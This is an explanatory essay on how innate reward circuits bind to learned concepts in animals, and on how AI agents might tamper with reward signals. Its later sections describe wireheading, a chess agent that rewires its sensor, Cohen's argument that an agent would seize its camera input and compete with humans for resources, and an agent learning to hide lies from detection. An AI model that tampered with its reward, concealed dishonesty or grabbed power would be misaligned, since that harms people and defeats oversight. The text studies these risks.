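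The mechanism begins with sensory signals, which go to both systems by separate, anatomically established routes. When someone eats a piece of cake, one copy of the taste signal reaches the insula, a part of the cortex, and another reaches the medulla in the brainstem. Signals from the eyes likewise reach both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a mostly innate system that quickly detects movement, faces and threats.

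The fixed circuits then respond to their copy of the sensory input. A sweet taste produces saliva, digestive hormones and reward. Meanwhile, the cortex represents what is happening, such as "I am eating the cake that my aunt makes", but the fixed circuits have no input that corresponds to the aunt.

Byrnes proposes that brains connect fixed sensory circuits to learned concepts through learned predictors called Thought Assessors. Each one takes the activity of many neurons in the learning subsystem as input and predicts the response of one fixed circuit. A simple version is a weighted sum, like the toy robot's value function. It learns by the same rule, with the fixed circuit's actual response *y* in place of the reward.

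Suppose neuron 412 encodes the aunt's cake in one person. Its activity is 1 when the person is about to eat the cake and 0 otherwise, and the salivation circuit then responds with *y* = 1. If the neuron's weight starts at 0 and each piece of cake closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, the weight reaches about 0.65 after 10 pieces and 0.88 after 20. If neuron 7,081 encodes the cake in somebody else, the same rule raises that neuron's weight instead. The genome only has to specify where the predictor gets *y*, which comes from a circuit in a fixed place.

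The mechanism does not need the genome to specify where the brain represents the concept, so it would work equally well in the reorganized brain of someone born blind. But the predictor connects to whatever forecasts the circuit's response, which may not be the concept that made the circuit useful to the animal's ancestors. If the cake always comes on a blue plate, the predictor also gives weight to a neuron that encodes the plate.

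In the last step, the forecast goes back to the steering subsystem, which can respond to it as well as to the senses. When the person thinks of a plan to get the cake, the predictors forecast saliva and digestive hormones, and the fixed circuits reward the thought. The person is then more likely to keep thinking about the plan and carry it out. The response also depends on the body's condition. If the person feels sick, the same forecast makes the plan less appealing.

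Most people can't salivate just by deciding to, but vividly imagining a salty cracker helps a little, and fetching a real one helps more.

Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of predictors for different responses, such as goosebumps, crying or fleeing. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal senses mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when another animal tickles or bats at it. In a baby, tickling or peekaboo activates the circuit. Over the years, a predictor learns to recognize more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, so an adult may laugh at a joke or an awkward remark. Researchers have found circuits involved in laughter-like responses in tickled rats, but the extension to jokes is conjecture.

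The article also cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types. This fits the idea that evolution built much more detail into the steering subsystem than into the cortex, but it could also be because these regions manage many different bodily functions. Other experiments the article cites identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that drive animals to seek company after isolation, and circuits that control mating. These experiments show that fixed regions help produce social motives, but they don't test the predictors.

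Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which signal to different compartments of the mushroom body, a brain region that learns associations. An arrangement like this could train many predictors separately.

The evidence from songbirds is more direct. A young bird memorizes an older tutor's song and then practices it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note comes out closer to the memorized song or further from it, so the reward signal depends on something the bird has learned, not just on a fixed property of the sound. The signal also depends on the situation, since responses to errors weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. But a memorized song is still close to sensory input, so the songbird evidence leaves open whether a concept like "a scientist I admire" can trigger reward in a similar way.

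Much of the rest is conjecture. Byrnes places the predictors mainly in the extended striatum, but nobody has confirmed this, and his account of social emotions such as shame is still incomplete. By the article's estimate, testing it properly would take several years and large brain-mapping projects. The learning rule also has the weakness seen with the hidden spider, since a predictor's forecast fades if the fixed circuit repeatedly fails to respond.

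### Salt-deprived rats

An experiment with rats shows that learned knowledge and a fixed bodily need can combine without further learning. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with metal levers that briefly appeared from the wall. One lever signaled that a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater would flow into the rat's mouth through a tube, and another signaled sugar water. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever.

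Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that cause a severe sodium deficiency, which the animals had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats ran to it, jumped on it and gnawed it, before tasting any salt in their new condition. The solution had always disgusted them, so they can't have learned from experience that it would now be pleasant.

An agent that stores only the average reward that has followed a cue would still avoid the lever. A sodium deficiency wouldn't change a stored value of −0.9 until the agent tasted salt again. MuZero has a similar limitation because it learns to predict rewards from those it received in training. It might take the new bodily state as an input, but it would have no past rewards for salt in that state to learn from.

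Byrnes explains the result with two separate quantities. When the lever appears, a learned predictor forecasts a salty taste, say with strength 0.9. A fixed circuit, specified by the genome, assigns that taste a value based on the body's need for sodium, say −1 normally and +1 during a deficiency. The lever's value is the product of the two, so it changes from −0.9 to +0.9 as soon as the deficiency begins.

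A planning agent could do the same if it could consult its true reward function about imagined situations, as AlphaZero can. Byrnes doubts that the cortex can do this, because the brain's reward depends on hormones, millions of pain receptors and the activity of whole brain regions. But the experiment does not rule this out. In either case, the rats respond to the lever as a sign of something their bodies need.

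The result is weak evidence of planning. The rats gnawed a lever that had never delivered anything in response to their actions, so gnawing it would be a strange way to get salt. In some other experiments, rats seem to need experience with a food in a new bodily state before they will work harder to get it. Sodium deficiency has also long been a danger to mammals, so they had many opportunities to evolve a circuit for it. The experiment therefore supports a link between a fixed circuit and a learned cue, but it provides little evidence about needs that the rats' ancestors never had.

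### Chicks that follow a red box

Newly hatched chicks and ducklings face a version of Turner's problem, because their genes can't contain a description of their particular mother. They solve it through imprinting, a rapid form of learning in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees early in life. In experiments described in *Imprinting* (1959), Eckhard Hess let mallard ducklings follow a moving decoy duck around a circular runway and later tested their attachment to it. The attachment was strongest in ducklings that first met the decoy 13 to 16 hours after hatching.

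Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1985) separated the innate part of imprinting from the learned part in *Interaction between Acquired Preferences and Developing Predispositions during Imprinting*. They hatched chicks in darkness, then showed some of them a rotating red box and others a rotating stuffed junglefowl, the wild relative of the chicken. They then let the chicks choose between the two objects. Soon after training, the choice depended on which object the chicks had seen. After about 24 hours, preferences had shifted toward the fowl, even in chicks that had seen only the box. So chicks learn a preference from experience, but they also develop a preference for birdlike objects without having seen a bird.

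The innate preference is crude. *Development of Filial Preferences in Dark-Reared Chicks* (Johnson and Horn, 1988) found that it depends mainly on the arrangement of a head and neck. The chicks liked a stuffed duck, and even a stuffed polecat, about as much as a junglefowl. Horn and his colleagues also found that damage to a small forebrain region impaired the learned preference but largely spared the innate one. This suggests that the two preferences depend on different circuits, which fits the general division Byrnes draws.

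In the discussion of Turner's essay, one participant treats imprinting as an example of "proxy matching". An innate circuit in the chick responds to something simple, such as a large moving object nearby. In a normal nest that object is almost always a parent, so the circuit's signal trains a detector for the parent. This learned detector then takes over, and the chick ignores other large moving objects. If a person is present at the critical time instead, the chick may imprint on the person.

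Turner answers that imprinting starts from direct sensory input, so the genome never has to locate a concept it cannot access. This is true of the innate circuit, but an older chick can recognize its own mother, and no gene specifies which neurons will represent her. The genome supplies a rough signal at the right time, and the chick learns the rest. The participant's account resembles Byrnes's in this respect, and both depend on an early environment in which the rough signal usually accompanies the right thing.

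We cannot tell from imprinting how the chick uses what it has learned. The innate signal might attach directly to a concept of the mother that the chick uses to choose its actions. Or the signal might only reward the chick for staying close to her, and the chick might develop the concept because it helps to get that reward. Another participant describes both possibilities and expects both to be partly true.

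### Bills, rods and beer bottles

A fixed circuit can also respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the real thing. A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot, and its chicks peck at the bill to make the parent bring up food. In *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response in the Newly Hatched Herring Gull Chick* (1950), Tinbergen and Perdeck counted how often chicks pecked at different models. A thin red rod with three white bands near the tip received about 26 percent more pecks than a realistic plaster model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an exaggerated object a supernormal stimulus.

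Chicks prefer the rod because their circuit appears to respond to features such as redness, contrast and a long, thin shape. In a nest, a parent's bill has more of these features than anything else, so there was no selection pressure to limit the response to the range found in real bills. When the experiment extended the features beyond that range, the response kept increasing.

Learning can make the preference more precise. *How an Instinct Is Learned* (Hailman, 1969) describes laughing gull chicks that at first peck about equally at models of their own species and of herring gulls. After about a week with their parents, they prefer models of their own species. As with imprinting, a crude response brings the chick into contact with the right object often enough for the chick to learn the details.

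*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes a more harmful case. In Western Australia, male jewel beetles tried to mate with brown beer bottles. The researchers placed four bottles on open ground, and within 30 minutes two of them had attracted beetles. In all, they saw six males on bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. Near another bottle, ants were eating a dead male. The bottles resembled the beetles' shiny brown wing covers in color, and their rows of small bumps reflected light in a similar way. A wine bottle of a different brown did not attract the males.

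This field observation covered only a few animals, but it shows how harmful a misfire can be. The male beetle's response depends on color, shine and texture, as a sensory goal would, and a bottle triggers it more strongly than a female does. The beetle's fixed response itself favors the wrong object, whereas in a chick that imprints on a person, the innate circuit works roughly as usual and the chick learns the wrong target from it. A correctly imprinted chick would usually ignore the person, but nothing suggests that a male beetle learns to ignore bottles.

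The salt, imprinting and gull experiments show that simple signals can direct animals toward cues, individuals and objects they have learned to recognize. The mistakes occur when an experimenter, or someone who throws away a bottle, breaks a connection that is reliable in the animals' usual environment. None of these experiments involves an abstract concept such as death or friendship, so they do not settle the dispute between Turner and his critics.

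### Evolution's success and its failure

People draw opposite lessons from this history. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats human evolution as a success because natural selection favors genes that replicate, and humans have become very numerous. If a typical great ape species scores 1, the essay scores humans above 10,000. It argues that intelligence could have made our ancestors lose interest in reproducing and die out. If this were common, archaeologists might have found ruins left by other, extinct intelligent species, but they haven't.

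On this reading, it doesn't matter that people rarely think about spreading their genes, because hunger, sexual desire and affection for children led them to have enough offspring. When one motive failed in some people, other motives still worked. Some people also care explicitly about their descendants and family lines. If the other motives began to fail too often, genes that promote this concern would become more common.

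The opposing reading starts from the goals that people have. Selection favored reproduction, but it produced creatures that want food, sex and company. Once people understood how reproduction works, they used that knowledge to have sex without having children. With contraception, as with the beetle's bottle, the sensory reward arrives without the result for which it evolved. Unlike the beetle, which mistakes a bottle for a female, people who use contraception know what they are doing. Their better world model has helped them separate the things they enjoy from the goal that selection favored, and has not made them pursue that goal.

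Critics of the essay also object to how it measures evolutionary success. They argue that selection within a species favors genes that become more common relative to other genes, even if the total population shrinks. In an invented example, carriers of a gene have 10 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene slightly reduces everyone's fertility. The gene would spread from 1 to 99 percent of the population in about 96 generations, even if the population fell by half over that time. By this standard, people who choose to have fewer children than they could raise are acting against what selection favors, however many humans there are.

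The essayist replies that evolution also acts on larger groups and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. One commenter adds that women have 2.3 children on average worldwide, above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and that groups with more children will gradually replace groups with fewer. Another doubts that genetic change will be fast enough to make this correction, since culture and technology now change much faster.

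Both readings can be right about the facts because they are about different things. The number of living humans measures how well a large collection of motives has worked so far, mostly in environments like those in which it evolved. The use of contraception shows what individuals do when they understand the difference between a reward and its original function. The population count is also biased, as the essay acknowledges, because only a species that survived can look back on its own evolution. We would see human success even if most intelligent species died out.

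Natural selection also corrected faulty circuits over millions of years, because animals whose circuits misfired badly left fewer descendants. This limits the comparison with AI because, as Turner notes, developers can't run many similar, highly capable systems and keep the ones that turn out to have good effects on the world.

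## Treating the sensory signal as evidence about the goal

Engineers who can't write down a goal about apricots can keep the person with the button but have the robot treat her presses as evidence of what she wants, rather than as something to maximize. If she presses the button after an apricot lands on the plate, she probably wants apricots there. But if the robot pressed the button itself, the reward isn't evidence of what she wants.

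An agent like this needs a model of how the signal arises, because the same reward supports different conclusions depending on its cause. Africa and Ting distinguish two ways in which a reward can mislead. The reward function may work as designed but measure something that poorly reflects what its designers want. Or the agent may interfere with the measurement, which Africa and Ting call wireheading. They argue that the two failures need different solutions. Researchers have developed the idea of treating reward as evidence to address each one.

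### Learning a utility function from rewards

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter designed *value reinforcement learning* for agents that can tamper with their reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the principal gives the state a score u(s), which reaches the agent as a possibly altered reward *r*. The agent starts with a list of candidate utility functions and gives each one a probability C(u). When it receives *r* in state *s*, it updates:

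C(u | s, r) = C(u) × [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)

The bracket is 1 if the candidate gives the state exactly the score *r*, and 0 otherwise. C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates that give the state that score. Each reward therefore eliminates every candidate that gives the state a different score.

The agent values an action by the utility it expects to see in the result, judged by what it will believe once the reward has arrived:

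V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

The sum runs over states, rewards and candidates, and *B* stands for the world model's predictions about states and observed rewards.

This change alone achieves nothing. After a reward of *r*, only candidates with u(s) = r survive, so the expected utility is *r*, and the agent maximizes reward just as before. Everitt and Hutter show the consequence with a chess program. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1 and probability 1/3 to one that scores a loss at 1. Both score a neutral position at 0. The program can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. The updated probability that its principal likes losses is then

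(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0) = 1.

By its own lights the program has discovered that it was right to lose, and it gives this plan a value of 1.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe the reward *r*, while C(r | s) is the probability that the principal would give it. The agent may take an action only if *B* and *C* are equal for every reward in every state the action might lead to. When the program rewires its sensor and loses, a reward of 1 has probability 1 under *B* but only 1/3 under *C*, so the rule excludes the plan. Losing without rewiring the sensor passes the test, but its value is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

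With this restriction, the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

which no longer contains the reward. The agent can still learn, because the rule only stops it from choosing actions that push its beliefs in a predictable direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you that there is milk, but seeing milk should. They advise against simply programming the agent with the reduced formula and updating C(u) at each step. Such an agent would expect its future self to maximize a different utility function, which would give it a reason to avoid learning.

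They also ran a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which its sensor was accurate.

The method assumes that *B* and *C* agree whenever the reward channel is intact. Designers might achieve this by finding a few states in which they are sure the channel is intact and calculating C(u) from the agent's predictions in those states. Two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation. The candidate utility functions must also include the right one, defined over the agent's own representation of states. The proof covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward.

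The rule also assumes that the reward equals the principal's true utility unless the agent deliberately interferes, so it doesn't allow for honest mistakes. If she mistakes a wax copy for an apricot and presses the button, the bracket is 0 for "she wants real apricots", and no later evidence can raise that candidate's probability above zero. A rule that allowed for mistakes would have to specify when she makes them, much as Lang and colleagues' learner needed a specification of what an evaluator believes.

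### A written reward as evidence about its own setting

Rewards can also mislead without any tampering. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function and checks it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never thought about, and may drive straight through it if it follows the written reward literally.

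Here the evidence is the whole reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to choose a reward function to the extent that it produces good behavior, by her true standards, in the environment she has in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, *w* a candidate for the weights she really wants, and φ̃ the average amount of grass, lava and so on that the robot encounters when it follows w̃ in the training environment. Then

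P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where β represents how good she is at writing rewards and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written. Multiplying this by a prior P(w) and rescaling gives the robot's belief about what she wants.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she can write either "avoid grass", which produces a route with no grass, or "ignore grass", which produces a shortcut over two cells of it. She writes "avoid grass". The robot considers three candidates equally likely beforehand, and β is 1:

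| What she really wants | Chance that she writes "avoid grass" | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 1 per cell, lava costs nothing | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Grass costs 1 per cell, lava costs 10 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Grass earns 1 per cell, lava costs nothing | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Her choice is good evidence about grass but none about lava. The training map contains no lava, so the top two candidates evaluate every route on it the same way.

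A robot that maximized expected reward would disregard most of this uncertainty, because only the average weight would matter. If lava were equally likely to be worth 10 and −10, the average would be 0 and the robot would ignore the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. This keeps the robot out of the lava, though they concede that it would also keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. They expect asking the designer further questions to work better.

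One of their tests comes close to the problem of sensory goals. The robot has two sensors that both label the terrain correctly during training. In the new environment, one sensor labels lava as the target and the other labels it as grass. A robot that takes its reward literally may head for the lava. The cautious robot considers it equally likely that the designer meant the other sensor, so it goes to a target on which both agree. Similarly, an apricot robot could reject a photograph that produces the right camera image but the wrong weight on its scale. But if a pebble brings the scale to the right weight, every candidate goal that uses only these two readings gives the photograph the maximum score, so its worst-case score is also the maximum.

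In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava and saw only 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the written reward was a linear function of those numbers, the robot avoided lava about as well as before. All methods did worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the method to work only if the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidate rewards can be richer than those the designer could write, but someone still has to supply them. The robot must also know which environment the designer had in mind, and the designer's errors must not be systematically biased. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write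 a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each reward as an observation. This makes their work easier and reveals more about what they want, but it wouldn't help if they overlooked the same thing every time.

### The box and the camera

In both methods, designers specify what the signal is evidence of. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne asked in 2022 what an advanced agent would conclude if it had to work this out itself. Cohen explains their argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

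Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as reward. This setup removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people want, but two hypotheses still explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The "distal" hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, while the "proximal" hypothesis is that it is the number in the camera's picture.

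The agent can test the two hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the reward depends on what the camera sees. The agent then rejects the distal hypothesis and sets out to control the camera's input. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that more energy can always reduce the risk that something damages the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all of it.

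The argument rests on these assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no strong initial bias toward the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. The agent can gain enough power to secure its reward.
6. Sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest.

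A calculation with invented numbers shows how the second, third and fourth work together. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step under either hypothesis, while controlling the camera's view earns 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true. An agent that considers the two hypotheses equally likely and has 1,000 steps left expects a total of 600 from honest work. If it uses one step to run a test and then acts on the result, it expects about 799. But if it gave the proximal hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance and had only five steps left, it would gain almost nothing from a test.

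Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. The hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on Earth evaluates a simulated game, and moving pawns is a poor way to test which one is true. He expects the assumption to hold for agents whose work already requires a detailed understanding of cameras and computers.

Cohen's interviewers suggest several ways to avoid the problem. One is to hold up pieces of paper during training and signal that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis could be revised to fit this, as "the number the camera sees when nobody is pressing the cancel button". The added complexity might eventually make the agent dismiss the hypothesis, and he would like researchers to find out whether that is practical. Tamper-proof wiring doesn't reassure him, because his argument already assumes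 that interference is hard enough to require taking over the world. The interviewers also suggest that the agent would just edit its own memory, and he answers that people could still shut it down the next day.

They also ask why designers can't simply tell the agent to improve the world. Cohen says he has seen no convincing way to turn such an instruction into a rule for choosing actions, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. Language models have weakened this reply, since strict written instructions can sharply reduce their cheating. But these don't always work, and Cohen's argument concerns agents that choose actions for long-term reward. Turner's doubt that training produces such agents applies here too.

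Value reinforcement learning does not settle which hypothesis the agent adopts. The camera is part of the state, so "the number the camera sees" is a possible utility function, and Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that some utility functions directly assign high utility to self-delusion. Suppose the agent considers the box and the camera equally likely to be what matters. If its world model already predicts that the reward will follow the paper, *B* and *C* differ and the rule forbids the test. If the world model is just as unsure, they match, so the rule permits the test, and the result eliminates the box hypothesis.

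The worst-case planning of inverse reward design does better. Suppose the box shows 0.3. Covering it with a paper that reads 1 is worth 1 if the camera matters but 0.3 if the box does, so the worst case is 0.3. Improving the world until the box shows 0.6 is worth 0.6 either way. A cautious agent chooses the improvement as long as it keeps considering both candidate goals. It can do this in inverse reward design because its evidence is a written reward function, not later rewards. An agent that kept learning from its rewards would rule out the box as the goal as soon as a falling leaf covered the display. Cohen also suggests cautious agents as a possible solution, along with agents that plan only for the short term or imitate people, and he has designed one that violates the second assumption.

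### Rewards from measurements and user feedback

David Silver and Richard Sutton's essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that AI agents should learn continually, and mainly from the consequences of their actions rather than from human judgements made in advance. The rewards would come from measurable signals, and The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* lists resting heart rate, CO₂ levels and test results among them. Human feedback would still count if it reflected what had happened, such as how a cake tasted or how someone felt after a workout.

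No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines many of them into one reward. The user's feedback adjusts the network, so it is in effect evidence about which measurements to reward. When someone asks a health assistant to make her fitter, the network might begin by rewarding a lower heart rate and longer sleep, then give these less weight if she reports feeling worse.

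If the network's settings stay constant, this is a sensory goal. In a set of slides, Sutton describes reward as "goals in terms of experience". If a drug lowers the user's heart rate as much as exercise does, the measurements may not distinguish the two. An agent may also find a way to supply the measurement itself. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a reward modeled on the relief of bodily needs, with a cap on the total they could earn. They learned to relieve the needs but left their tasks unsolved, and they did worse than without the signal. Solving the tasks would have earned more in every setting the researchers checked, so the agents failed because they didn't learn the best available strategy. A modest penalty for resetting the signal got them to do the tasks again.

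Byrnes criticizes the proposal in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he calls Silver and Sutton's analysis of reward functions "cursory and flawed". His main example is a penalty for lying. The reward function can apply the penalty only when someone catches the lie, so it penalizes getting caught rather than lying. If a lie gains the agent 1 and getting caught loses it 10, lying increases its expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below one in ten. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to one in a hundred, but an agent that learns to hide its lies better can still bring its chance of detection below that.

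Byrnes accepts that adjusting rewards can correct faults people see. In a reply to a commenter, he guessed that AI companies would soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 this way, without new ideas. That guess was too optimistic, since models still cheated in AISI's 2026 tests. He also expects continual learning to make new situations familiar quickly, except when an action is irreversible or the agent deliberately avoids exploring.

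Adjustable signals escape the limit on sensory goals only as far as the user can find out what the sensors miss. She has senses and a world model that the assistant lacks, so if the drug leaves her breathless on the stairs, she can complain, and the network can learn to reward something other than a low heart rate. But two courses of events that produce the same measurements and leave her with the same impressions will still get the same reward. If the drug does damage that goes unnoticed for ten years, neither the heart monitor nor her feedback will count against the drug until then. Adjustment also gives the agent a reason to influence her impressions, because they now affect its future rewards.

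### Reward as evidence in minds

Natural minds may already treat reward as evidence. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what, if anything, in people corresponds to the reward function of reinforcement learning. In his view, reward should be simple enough for innate circuits to produce, since it updates what people learn. It should also be what people ultimately try to obtain, and the two demands are hard to meet together.

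He rejects two existing accounts of reward. According to *nativism*, reward is the innate signal that food, sex or bodily harm triggers. This explains learning well, but it makes science and love mere means of getting more of the signal. It also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal, whereas people regard compulsive scrolling through bad news as a problem and can resist it on reflection. According to the *goal-based view*, reward is achieving things people want for their own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. But people have to acquire such goals, and if they do so by learning, that learning already needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide.

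De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a latent quantity he calls basic value. He compares them to retinal signals, which update a person's estimate of an object's distance but are not what the estimate is about. On this view, an artificially produced reward is like an optical illusion that people can discount once they know its cause. Reasoning can also change a value directly, as when someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

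In his formal version, an unknown parameter θ determines the basic value of each step, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ after every observation. He argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can also find the right values, without Bayes' rule, if the signal equals basic value on average at each step. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the agent never learns the right values.

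Only the Bayesian version resists wireheading. A simple learning rule raises the value of whatever preceded a reward, even if the agent faked the reward. To discount a faked reward, the agent must represent where the signal came from and know that rewards from that source provide no evidence about θ.

The human evidence for the proposal could also have other explanations. In the discussion of Byrnes's criticism, one commenter mentions a revolutionary who lets captors torture him to death rather than reveal a secret. Byrnes thinks innate rewards can explain this, because the wish for admiration is one of them and competes with pain. That would be a form of nativism with a longer list of rewards, combined with learned values. The same commenter finds it plausible that people would choose wireheading after enough reflection, which would weaken the intuition that wireheading is a mistake.

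De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivating an agent, and doesn't claim that it is a real property of the world. In his example, Kurt optimizes for holiness even if nothing is holy. This definition is enough to describe Kurt's psychology, but if an engineer builds an agent on the same pattern, θ has to stand for what people want, and the agent needs a rule for how likely each signal is under each possible θ. For the apricot robot, that rule has to connect button presses to fruit, which requires a variable for the fruit.

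## Defining the goal over the world model, and translating it when the model changes

If the apricot robot's world model has a variable for the fruit, its designers could drop the button and score the robot on that variable. Hibbard proposed this approach in 2012 as a remedy for self-delusion. In his first example, he can't see his dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. When he watches a film, he sees and hears events that never happened, but he uses them to update his picture of a make-believe world and leaves his beliefs about the real one unchanged.

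### Utility over hidden states

Hibbard's agent works in two stages. At first it acts only to learn about its environment, and it looks for the single program *q* that best explains its history *h*, with a preference for short programs. Once the model predicts well enough, the agent switches to its permanent utility function,

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where *z* is a history of the model's hidden states. The agent works out which hidden histories could lie behind its record, scores each of them and weights the scores by their probabilities. This resembles the earlier score r(h), except that u_q applies to the states of a model that the agent has learned and that may be wrong, not to the true states of the world.

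Hibbard tries the idea on an environment with three yes-or-no variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true before, except that one time in a hundred the result is flipped. The agent has two sensors, which show *s* and *v*. It can also overwrite both sensors with any values, which gives it a small delusion box. The agent scores 1 when its guess matches *r*, which neither sensor shows, and 0 otherwise.

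The designers can't refer to *r* by name, because the agent has no model yet. The sensors usually repeat a sequence of seven pairs of readings. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, so they can't record the position in a cycle of seven. The sequence also resumes in the right place after the agent has overwritten the sensors for a few steps. Something outside the sensors must be storing the position, and the shortest model that explains this has a third variable. The designers' description then identifies *r*.

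While the agent leaves its sensors alone, it is never wrong about *r*, because *r* always equals the previous reading of *s*. If it overwrites them, it has to calculate *r* from the last true readings, and each random flip of *s* can make the calculation wrong. Under these rules, its guess is right about 96 percent of the time after 7 steps, 72 percent after 70 and barely more than 50 percent after 700. The agent's model predicts this loss of accuracy, so the agent doesn't overwrite its sensors. An agent with the sensory goal "the first sensor shows true" would permanently overwrite that sensor.

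The goal can also concern something a sensor does show. In another of Hibbard's examples, a variable takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent has to predict its next value. An agent that watches the variable predicts three values out of four with certainty and guesses the fourth, averaging 0.875, while one that overwrites its sensor averages 0.5. The agent learns that the variable and the sensor are different by briefly overwriting the sensor and then seeing the old value come back.

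Both examples directly reward accurate guesses. A goal about apricots gives the agent a reason to keep looking even without such a reward, because looking can improve its choices. Suppose the robot puts the probability of an apricot on the plate at 0.53, and it can swap the object for another that is an apricot with probability 0.9. Without looking, its best choice is to swap, for an expected score of 0.9. If it first examines the object closely enough to recognize wax, and swaps it only if it is wax, its expected score is 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.9, or about 0.95. Putting a photograph in front of the camera would not raise this score.

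Hibbard does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. The protection also depends on uncertainty. If *s* never flipped at random, the agent could calculate *r* forever from a few early readings and would lose nothing by overwriting the sensors. It would have no reason to delude itself or to keep watching, so it could miss evidence that its model was wrong.

He proves that such an agent would not choose to rewrite its utility function, because it judges the rewrite by its current function. The proof assumes that nothing else can alter the agent's program, that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, and that it discounts the future at a constant rate. The result also applies to sensory goals, so it doesn't help if the original goal was a mistake.

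Binding is also easy in the examples, because with three variables and two sensors, only one variable fits the description "the variable that neither sensor shows". Hibbard imagines real designers identifying a person by name, address and photographs, and defining utility by that person's health. He assumes that some algorithm can find the matching structures in the learned model. If the algorithm finds none, the agent fails or keeps exploring until the algorithm finds them.

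### Looking for diamonds inside a program

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines how hard this matching is for a goal that seems easy to define. The goal is to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the programs up to a certain length and running time.

The designers know the format of each program's output, because it has to match the data from the agent's webcam, but they don't know how the program represents the world internally. Even if a program predicts the webcam data perfectly and contains a model of every atom in the room, the designers have no general rule for finding the atoms in its memory or working out how it encodes them. So they can only score the output, which gives them an agent that shows its webcam pictures of diamonds.

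The designers could instead allow only hypotheses that describe the world as a collection of atoms, each with a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. To measure diamond, the agent counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. But if the designers did this in 1900, before physicists knew about nuclei or quantum mechanics, no ordinary arrangement of such atoms would behave like the real world. According to Arbital, the simplest hypothesis left would be an enormous computer, built out of the old kind of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer. It would be indifferent to real diamonds, because in its model they are only part of the simulation.

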